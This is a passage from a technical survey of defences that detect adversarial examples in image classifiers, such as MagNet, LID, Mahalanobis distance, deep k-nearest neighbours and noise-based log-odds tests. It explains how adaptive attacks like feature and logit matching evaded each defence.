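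Here $\ell_{R_j}$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss for the classifier after reformer $R_j$, and $D_j$ is the score of detector $j$, with threshold $\tau_j$. The attack searches for suitable values of $c$ and $d$ together. To leave a margin for error, Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds of their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, instead of the defender's 0.1%. They also required the wrong label's logit to lead by 1.

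The resulting images fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had never seen its autoencoders. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The public code lacked the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the description.

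They also broke APE-GAN, which uses a different kind of generative model to move images back to the surface and doesn't reject any. In one comparison, the adversarial examples were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the attack made the repair step increase that distance to 5.8. Training a model to rebuild clean images doesn't guarantee how it will handle an image optimized against it.

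### An attack that ignores MagNet

An attacker may not need to know about MagNet to bypass it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked only the undefended classifier and penalized the L1 size of the perturbation, as Sharma and Chen had done against feature squeezing. At each step, the attack cancels changes below a cutoff and shrinks the rest, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most.

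About 90% of the L1 attack's images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The L1 attack's images had a larger L2 distortion, about 2.8 compared with 1.5 on MNIST. But the ordinary attack still succeeded less often when its confidence was raised, which also increases its distortion, so the shape of the change seems to matter as well as its size. The L1 attack did best at a confidence of 15, in the range where Lu and colleagues also found that the reformer was starting to fail and the detectors were not yet effective.

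The attacks were tested on a newly trained copy of MagNet that did not reproduce the original results, so the exact success rates may be too high for the original system. Adding Jensen-Shannon detectors to the copy cut the best success rate on MNIST to 56%. On CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3, helped against the ordinary attack but raised the L1 attack's best success rate from 80% to 94%.

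### Generative classifiers that can reject an image

MagNet's autoencoders are separate from the classifier, so the surface they learn may differ from the one that matters for the classifier's decisions. A generative classifier uses one model for both classification and detection. It learns what images of each class look like, chooses the class that makes an input image most probable, and can reject the image if even that probability is low.

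Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built several versions. To score class $k$ in the most robust one, an encoder turns the image and the class into a distribution $q$ over codes, and the classifier draws ten codes $\eta$ from it. One decoder rebuilds the image as $x^*$ from each code, and another predicts the class probabilities $y^*$. Each code then receives the score

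$$s = -\|x - x^*\|_2^2 + \log y^*_k + \log p(\eta) - \log q(\eta)$$

The four terms measure how well the code rebuilds the image, how strongly it indicates class $k$, how common such a code is, and how likely the encoder was to produce it. The last term corrects for the encoder producing some codes more often than others. The logit for class $k$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^s$ over the ten codes.

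Li and colleagues proposed three tests for rejecting an image: a low overall likelihood, a low joint likelihood of the image and its predicted class, or unusual class probabilities. The last test performed best. It computes $D_{KL}(\bar{p}_c \,\|\, F(x))$, where $F(x)$ is the classifier's class probabilities for the image and $\bar{p}_c$ is the average of these probabilities over training images of the predicted class $c$. With two classes, if the average prediction for dogs is (0.95, 0.05), an image labeled dog with probabilities (0.55, 0.45) gives a divergence of 0.41.

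This test caught more than 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST at a 5% false positive rate. These attacks end near the decision boundary, where the class probabilities are unusually close together. Purely generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Li and colleagues applied the method to hidden features from VGG, an ordinary network, and accuracy rose to about 90%. They also attacked the classifier and the detector jointly. When the attack lowered the detection rate, the classifier became more accurate. They concluded that this attack couldn't break both, but didn't claim robustness against every attack.

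Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak because accuracy on MNIST stayed above 0% even at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every digit into the same gray square. A crude test with thousands of random perturbations then pushed accuracy on MNIST below 50% at a budget of only 0.3. The test succeeded because of the classifier's random codes, which led it to mislabel even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time when someone submitted it repeatedly. At that rate, an attacker who changes nothing needs about 10 to 20 tries on average to get a wrong label. Drawing more codes would fix this, but each prediction would require more computation.

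Tramèr and colleagues found that, of the four terms, only the label decoder's term, $\log y^*_k$, differed much between classes. Suppose the other terms add up to −50.0 for "cat" and −50.5 for "dog", while the label term is −0.1 for "cat" and −6 for "dog". Nearly all of cat's lead comes from the label term, so an attacker can ignore the other terms. This also weakens the case for the design, since the classifier's choice depends little on how well each class explains the image.

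PGD on the label term alone, averaged over 100 codes, cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets. The detector flagged only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Trying to lower the divergence directly was slow and didn't work, so Tramèr and colleagues matched hidden features instead, a method known as a feature adversary. They took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

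where $\Phi$ stands for the VGG features. If an altered cat has almost the same features as a clean truck, everything computed from those features is almost the same too, including the label and the divergence. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255. It would probably also defeat the two likelihood tests, which depend on the same features.

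On the MNIST model, which works directly on pixels, each adversarial example succeeded 90% of the time. The failures came from the random codes. Tramèr and colleagues then fixed the random draws, which didn't affect the model's accuracy, and attacked the label term, stopping as soon as the detector accepted the image. This attack succeeded every time.

Detectors based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images by competing with another that judges them, face the same kind of joint attack. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports a white-box test in which an attacker allowed to make changes of any size moved every image into the target class undetected. That success rate alone is weak evidence against the detector, because an attacker with no limit could submit a genuine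 picture of the target class, so the distortion needed to evade the detector matters more.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models describe photographs far better than these earlier generative models, so they are natural candidates for detectors. They train on clean images with known amounts of random noise added, and learn which direction to change a noisy image in to make it more probable. This direction is called the score, written $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images at noise level $t$. If a pixel value follows a bell curve with average 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, its score at 0.6 is −(0.6 − 0.5)/0.1² = −10, which points back toward the average.

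Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that the size of the score at a single noise level overlaps heavily between clean and adversarial images. They therefore add noise at many levels and average the scores:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_t \left[ \nabla_x \log p_t(x) \right]$$

The detector compares this average with those of a set of clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy from the earlier statistical tests. Here one of the two sets contains only the image under test, so the detector can reject individual images. The comparison uses a kernel trained partly on single-step attacks, so the method needs some adversarial examples.

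With a budget of 4/255, the AUC was at least 0.999 against all twelve attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same comparison on raw ImageNet images had an AUC of only about 0.71, so nearly all of the signal came from the diffusion model. Even the two attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe as adaptive, AutoAttack and the Minimum-Margin attack, target only the classifier, so the AUCs apply to a zero-knowledge attacker. The iterative attacks also ran for only five steps by default. The diffusion model and the kernel both have gradients, so an attacker who knows the detector could add its score to the loss and average over the random noise. Each step would take a lot of computation, because the detector uses 20 noise levels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

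*DiffDefense* (2023) also uses reconstruction error to detect attacks, but with a diffusion model instead of an autoencoder. Clean images had lower error, which distinguished them from images produced by five kinds of attack with an AUC of at least 0.99. The standard forms of these attacks are designed to cause a wrong label, not to keep the reconstruction error low. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) also passes ImageNet images through a diffusion model and back to tell clean images from attacked ones.

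Attackers can also target diffusion models that take an image as input. In these attacks, the perturbation grows during generation and makes the outputs less varied, and *DADet* (2025) uses both effects to detect them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was above 84% for three attacks.

Attackers can manipulate reconstruction error. Some detectors of AI-generated images flag a picture if an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs it unusually well. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) generally brought the AUC of three such detectors to 0.5 or below with changes of 3/255 or 4/255. Their attack raises the error to make a generated picture look real, while an attacker facing MagNet or DiffDefense has to keep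 the error low and also fool a classifier.

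## Distance to training examples: local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours

A defender can judge whether a new image looks like clean data by keeping the training images and measuring how far the new image lies from them, which is simpler than using a generative model.

Distances between pixels are a poor way to detect adversarial examples, because an adversarial example is close to its original by design. An altered cat image has nearly the same neighbors among the training images as the unaltered one. In the classifier's last layers, however, it must resemble the wrong class, or the label wouldn't change. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) point out in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that some layer in between must have moved it there. Detectors of this kind therefore measure distances between hidden features, as the kernel density detector did, and most combine several layers.

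### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backward from this growth to a number of dimensions. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate is

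$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The natural logarithms of 4 divided by each distance are 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0, which add up to 2.37. Dividing the number of neighbors by this sum gives an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality of 4 / 2.37 = 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the sum is 0.32 and the estimate is 12.5. Neighbors at nearly equal distances suggest many dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

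LID depends only on the ratios between a point's distances to its nearest neighbors, so it can differ between two points with the same density around them. Ma and colleagues give an example of a normal and an adversarial point with the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbors, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36. They expected adversarial examples to have higher LIDs in general, because clean images lie near a surface with few dimensions, while an attack can move an image in any direction, to a place where its neighbors come from several such surfaces.

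The detector compares each image with a random batch of 100 clean ones. It computes one LID estimate for each layer of the classifier (26 in the CIFAR-10 network), usually from the image's 20 nearest neighbors in the batch. A logistic regression then combines the estimates into a single score using learned weights. Ma and colleagues trained it on clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise, so that it wouldn't classify ordinary noise as an attack.

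Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the LID detector had an AUC of 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. A combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty reached 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91 on the same datasets, in that order. The LID detector did worse against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.82.

Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector by adding the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of one late layer to the Carlini-Wagner loss. When the detector used only that layer, the attack failed on every MNIST image, 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 97% of SVHN images. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all the layers. They concluded that including LID in the attack doesn't make detection harder.

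The failure rates are too high to support that conclusion. The attack had no limit on distortion, so it could have turned each image into a genuine picture of another class, which the detector would normally accept. Where the attack failed, its optimization must have become stuck. The gradient of the LID score treats the current nearest neighbors as fixed, but a step can change which images are nearest, so following the gradient may not lower the score.

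Other researchers obtained the trained detector from Ma and colleagues in 2018 and tested it on high-confidence adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.015, or about 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, while the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unaltered images. As with feature squeezing, even a zero-knowledge attacker could therefore bypass the detector by making examples that the classifier mislabels with higher confidence.

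A high LID may partly be a side effect of attacks that stop near the decision boundary, where neighbors come from several classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because one attack in the original tests took 50 steps regardless of when the label changed, and the detector trained on it still had an AUC of 0.998.

Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterize adversarial examples, not to offer "a pure defense method". They used attacks with default settings and left testing other confidence settings to future work. The bypass therefore discredits a use of LID that they had only suggested, although their adaptive test had made it look promising.

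### Mahalanobis distance

An image can lie close to the average of a class and still be unusual for it, if it differs in a direction in which members of the class hardly vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took this into account. For each class $c$, they computed the average $\mu_c$ of the hidden features $f(x)$ over the training images. They also computed one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class average and how they vary together. The score is

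$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a low score is suspicious.

Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and the nearest class has its mean at (0, 0). An image at (2, 0) is at a plain distance of 2 but only one standard deviation away, so it scores −1. An image at (0, 1) is at a plain distance of 1 but five standard deviations away, so it scores −25. Mahalanobis distance correctly identifies the second image as more suspicious, even though it is closer to the mean in plain distance.

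Lee and colleagues justified the formula by relating it to softmax classifiers. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. A softmax classifier's features don't necessarily follow such distributions, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that a trained network's features "might". In their experiments, labeling each image by its nearest class in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

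The full detector also shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separated clean and abnormal inputs better in the paper's tests. It then combines the scores of several layers with a logistic regression trained partly on adversarial examples. The table shows its AUC on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. In the last column, the regression's adversarial training examples all came from the fast gradient sign method.

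| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Iterative version | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| LID | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The paper's introduction describes its best Carlini-Wagner result, 95.8%, as the share of attacks detected when 95% of clean images pass. The results section reports the same number as an AUC. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.958 would catch only about 79% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

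Lee and colleagues tested no attack designed to evade the detector, so their results apply only to a zero-knowledge attacker. The detector's first step already computes the gradient that raises its score, so an adaptive attacker could start by adding that gradient to the attack. If Tramèr is right that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, AUCs this high would probably fall under a strong adaptive attack.

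*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score that ignores the classes detected the same four kinds of attack about as well as the original. Much of the signal may therefore come from features that have little effect on the predicted label. An attacker can often restore such features to normal values while keeping the wrong label, as attackers did with the detectors based on the last principal components.

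### Credibility from nearest neighbors

The deep k-nearest neighbors method of Papernot and McDaniel checks whether the training data support a label for an image $x$. For each layer of the network, it finds the 75 training images whose features are most similar to those of $x$. The nonconformity of $x$ with label $j$, written $\alpha(x, j)$, is the number of these neighbors, over all layers, whose label is not $j$.

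To decide whether a given number is unusual, the method uses a calibration set $A$ of held-out images with known labels (750 for MNIST). It computes the share of them that fit their correct label no better than $x$ fits label $j$:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A : \alpha(a, y_a) \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

Here $y_a$ is the correct label of $a$. The method predicts the label with the highest $p_j(x)$, and that value is the prediction's credibility.

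With four layers, there are 300 neighbors. If 290 of a clean image's neighbors are sevens, its nonconformity with "7" is 10. If 600 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 10, the image's credibility is 0.8. After an attack, 180 neighbors might be ones and 120 sevens. The method then predicts "1" with a nonconformity of 120, and if only 15 calibration images have a nonconformity at least that high, the credibility is 0.02. A system that rejects images with credibility below 0.1 would accept the clean image and reject the altered one.

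Sometimes the neighbors also recovered the correct label. On MNIST, the network alone classified 0.7% of Carlini-Wagner examples correctly, while the neighbor method classified 94.4% correctly. The improvement was much smaller for an iterative attack that continued past the decision boundary. Accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 16.8%, but most of the remaining mistakes had low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel also ran an adaptive attack, a feature adversary that changed each image to make its first-layer features match those of one image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful images were ambiguous or really did show the wrong digit.

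Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, noted that this attack demands more than it needs to. The attacker doesn't have to copy one image's features, only to get enough neighbors from the wrong class. Their attack selects $m$ nearby training images $x_i$ from that class and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\lambda} \sigma\left(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x')\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

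where $f_\lambda$ gives the features of layer $\lambda$ and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance to the 75th neighbor. A training image counts as a neighbor or it doesn't, which gives no useful gradient, so $\sigma$ replaces this jump with a smooth curve. With $\eta_\lambda = 5$, an image at distance 5.5 contributes 0.88 and one at 4.5 contributes 0.12. An image at distance 9 contributes almost exactly 1, and moving slightly closer to it changes nothing. The attack thus concentrates on training images that are about to become neighbors.

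On MNIST, changes of up to 0.2 per pixel cut the method's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, and changes of up to 0.3 cut it to zero. The earlier adaptive attack left accuracy at 88.9% with the 0.2 limit. Sitawarin and Wagner found that a few of their adversarial digits were ambiguous to people, but attacks with a per-pixel limit usually didn't noticeably change the digit's meaning.

Rejecting images with a credibility below 0.1 helped, but 28% of the adversarial examples still passed at a budget of 0.2, and 43% at 0.3. This threshold also lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.2%. Some loss is inherent because credibility ranks an image against clean ones, so a threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of clean images. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, yet with an L2 budget of about 3.5 instead of a per-pixel limit, it reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced adversarial images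 with an average credibility of 0.38, far above the threshold.

This attack chose its training images only at the start, although other images may become nearest as the attack proceeds. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, regularly updated the selection and the distance threshold, and also started some searches from images of the wrong class. Against a plain five-neighbor classifier that distinguished threes from fives by their pixels, this reduced the average distortion from 3.98 to 3.09. They then attacked deep k-nearest neighbors and two related defenses, all of which had looked more robust under weaker attacks. None was more robust than an adversarially trained network. Updating the neighbors would also address the problem that probably stalled the adaptive attack on LID.

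### GradID

In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) apply intrinsic dimensionality to the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its parameters, usually those of the last layer. They expect adversarial images to produce gradients with a lower intrinsic dimension than clean images do. To test an image, the detector adds the image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the image if the estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images.

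The detector caught 92.7% to 100% of the images from five attacks on CIFAR-10, and 85.4% to 95.3% on photographs from COCO. The paper gives no false positive rate, but these percentiles imply the detector rejects about 20% of clean images, four times the usual 5%.

A more basic problem is that the loss depends on the image's true label, which the published procedure takes as an input even for the image under test. For the last layer, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the gap is 0.01, and if an attack lowers that probability to 1%, the gap is 0.99, so a large gradient directly indicates a mistake. A defender who knew the true label could find the mistake by comparing the label with the prediction, so if the experiments used true labels, the detection rates are weak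 evidence of how well the method would work in practice. Razmjoo and colleagues list their focus on non-adaptive attacks as a limitation.

### GeoDetect

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the older scores to vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a shared feature space. They found that clean images vary mainly along a few directions in this space and argued that attacks push images away from those directions. Their detector compares an image with clean ones using LID, average distance to the nearest neighbors, Mahalanobis distance or kernel density. On one version of CLIP, all four scores had an AUC of at least 0.96 across five classification datasets against ordinary attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

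They also tested LID and neighbor distance against an attacker who knows the model and the type of detector. The attacker tries to mislead the model while lowering the detector's score, but computes that score with a different batch of clean images from the detector's. The table shows the AUC for attacks on the image representation when the models matched Flickr30k images and captions. ALBEF and TCL are two other vision-language models.

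| Model | Neighbor distance, ordinary attack | Neighbor distance, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

These numbers don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust. Neighbor distance is no better than guessing on two of the models, and on one version of CLIP, LID scores most adversarial images as cleaner than clean ones. The detectors did better on COCO, where the AUC under adaptive attack was 0.68 to 0.74 for neighbor distance and 0.84 to 0.95 for LID.

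Even the better results may overstate the protection, because the attack took few steps and gave the detector's score a single fixed weight. For CLIP, the attack estimated LID from 20 neighbors, while the detector used 100. When the attack targeted the combined image and text representation of ALBEF or TCL, adding LID to the loss made the images easier to detect, raising the detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.90 in one case, so a real attacker would have kept the ordinary attack. Giving the attacker a different clean batch from the detector's is fair if the defender draws a new one each time, but the attacker could average the score over many batches, as with other random defenses.

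Some of the drop in AUC could also come from altered images that no longer fooled the model, since the AUC includes failed attacks. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect also withstood a stronger attack that alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector. But they also call an AUC of 0.51 "robust", so the claim means little without the numbers.

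## Testing how predictions respond to random noise

Distance-based detectors need stored clean images to compare each new image with. A defender can instead add random noise to the image and see how the classifier's predictions change. Like a light blur, the noise should change the predictions more for an adversarial example than for a clean image. Dropout uncertainty is similar, but the randomness is inside the network.

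### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that noise usually doesn't restore the correct label but does move the logits toward it. Their test looks for this movement. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. For every other class $i$, the test computes how much the difference between the two logits changes, on average, under noise $\eta$:

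$$D_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\left(Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_{\hat{y}}\right) - \left(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_{\hat{y}}\right)\right]$$

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, also called the log-odds. It is negative without noise, because $\hat{y}$ has the highest logit, and it rises if noise helps class $i$ catch up. Here is an invented example in which the classifier labels both images "dog":

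| Image | Dog | Cat | Truck | Cat minus dog | Truck minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 9 | 4 | 1 | −5 | −8 |
| Clean dog, average with noise | 8.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| Altered cat | 9 | 5 | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Altered cat, average with noise | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

For the clean dog, the differences rise by 0.7 and 0.6. For the altered cat, they rise by 3.5 and 2.5, even though the classifier still labels it "dog".

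Some classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same rise can be normal for one pair and suspicious for another. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract the average rise for each pair of classes on clean images and divide by the standard deviation. If clean dog images move toward "cat" by 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the altered cat image gets a score of (3.5 − 0.7) / 0.7 = 4. Each pair has its own threshold, and the detector rejects the image if any score reaches its threshold. It also guesses that the correct label is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

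The test caught nearly all ordinary PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it caught 99.1% of attacks on a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 1.9% of clean images.

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that takes the noise into account. At each step, PGD followed the average gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image, which should produce a wrong label that stays the same when noise is added. Against this attack, detection on the wide residual network fell to 71.4%, at a higher false positive rate of 4.5%. About 29% of these attacks therefore evaded the detector, although Roth and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knows about the defense can't evade it.

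### Too fragile or too confident

To see why the noise-aware attack did so poorly, Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two parts. Rearranging the formula gives

$$D_i(x) = \underbrace{Z(x)_{\hat{y}} - Z(x)_i}_{\text{lead without noise}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z(x+\eta)_{\hat{y}} - Z(x+\eta)_i\right]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}$$

The statistic is therefore the amount of its lead that the predicted class loses to noise. It can be large because the image is sensitive to noise, which makes the second term small or negative, or because the classifier is abnormally confident, which makes the first term large. These invented numbers show how each attack fares against a threshold of 4:

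| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Noise-averaged PGD | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack gives the wrong label only a small lead over the other labels, which noise removes, while PGD gives it an abnormally large lead. Averaging the loss over noise makes the wrong label more stable, but the loss still pushes confidence as high as possible, and the test flags excess confidence. A better attack has to match the confidence and stability of a clean image.

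### Copying the logits of a clean image

Tramèr and colleagues did this by picking a clean image $x_t$ from another class and using PGD to minimize

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

For example, to disguise a cat as a dog, the attack might alter the cat image to match a clean dog image's logits of 9, 4 and 1. The dog label then has the same lead as it does on the real dog image, and increasing that lead further raises the loss.

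On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, this logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that needs more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per image, caught only 10%. The extra tests may not have helped because a system that rejects an image for failing any one of ten tests must make each test more lenient to keep the same false positive rate.

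Logit matching is a feature adversary, like the attack that defeated the generative classifiers, but it matches the logits instead of a hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues introduced feature adversaries in 2015. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) contrasts them with "label adversaries", which only change the classifier's answer. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, when Sabour and colleagues converted the altered images' internal representations back into pictures, the results looked like the target images.

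Matching one layer usually takes care of every statistic computed from it, so the attacker doesn't have to write a loss for each. The noise test is a partial exception, because it also looks at the logits of $x' + \eta$. Two images can have the same logits and still respond differently to noise, which is probably why some of the attacks were caught. To control the response as well, Tramèr and colleagues used expectation over transformation. The technique comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which addressed a different problem: adversarial images tended to stop working when the camera angle or viewpoint changed. The attacker optimizes the average loss over many random changes and estimates its gradient from $n$ samples. For added noise, this is

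$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(x'+\eta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} L(x'+\eta_k)$$

with new samples $\eta_k$ at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the logit-matching loss in this way, the attack still fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images. The altered images looked less suspicious to the detector than clean ones, some of which it does reject. Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging, but with a loss that rewarded excess confidence.

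Logit matching may work less well on an adversarially trained classifier. Earlier research found it hard to make such a classifier give an image the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise test would work with adversarially trained classifiers.

### Retraining on the new attack

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently developed a very similar attack. It copies the average logits of a whole class rather than those of a single image. One part of the loss pulls the altered image's logits toward the average for clean images of the target class. The other part pulls the logits it produces when noise is added toward the average for noisy images of that class.

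They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise and can learn irregularities besides movement toward the correct class. The table shows how many attacks each detector caught on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, with a budget of 8/255 and one of the four noise levels they tried.

| Detector | Attack without noise | Noise-averaged attack | Copying class averages |
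|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

At the highest noise level, the log-odds test still caught 88% of noise-averaged attacks. Those attacks aimed for a gap of 50 between the logits, so the test probably caught many of them because of their excess confidence.

Training the neural network on the new attack raised its detection rate to 62.7%, possibly because logits so close to a class average are unusual. But when Hosseini and colleagues added the retrained detector's output to the attacker's loss, detection fell to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the attacks that copied class averages, but only 2.9% of new attacks designed against it.

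They concluded that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence supports this for an ordinary classifier, where an attacker can set the ten logits to almost any values. They didn't test a classifier trained to resist this.

### Attackers who can't see the parameters

An attacker without the classifier's parameters can't directly compute the gradients of its logits, so the noise test might still be useful against them. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this with an attacker who submits training images to the defended system, trains a substitute classifier on the answers, and makes adversarial examples for the substitute.

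An attacker with all the CIFAR-10 training data, using an iterative attack with momentum, failed on 25.9% of images without the detector and on 57.8% with it. Across five attackers with between 1% and 100% of the training data, the detector raised the failure rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, the average increase was only 2.3 points.

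Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from rejecting too many images, whether or not they are adversarial. Mahmood and colleagues' version of the detector lowered accuracy on clean images by 21 points, while Roth and colleagues reported a loss of 0.2 points for their system, which also tries to correct labels. If false alarms caused the entire 21-point loss, the detector rejected about 23% of the clean images that the classifier labeled correctly. Rejecting 23% of adversarial images at random would by itself raise the attack's failure rate from 25.9% to about 43%.

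The rebuilt detector may also not have worked as intended. Its reported accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.3% to 99.3% as the nominal false positive rate went from 1% to 80%, when it should have fallen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the original test.

### Testing for too much stability

An adversarial example can withstand noise if it lies inside the wrong class, far from any decision boundary. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to catch such examples with a second test, which rejects images that are too hard to attack.

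The noise test compares an image's class probabilities with and without added noise and rejects the image if the L1 distance between them is too large. The second test runs a gradient-based attack on the submitted image and counts the steps needed to change its label. It runs the attack once toward a chosen class and once toward any class other than the current prediction. Clean images usually need only a few steps, since a small adversarial change exists for almost every image. The detector rejects an image that needs too many.

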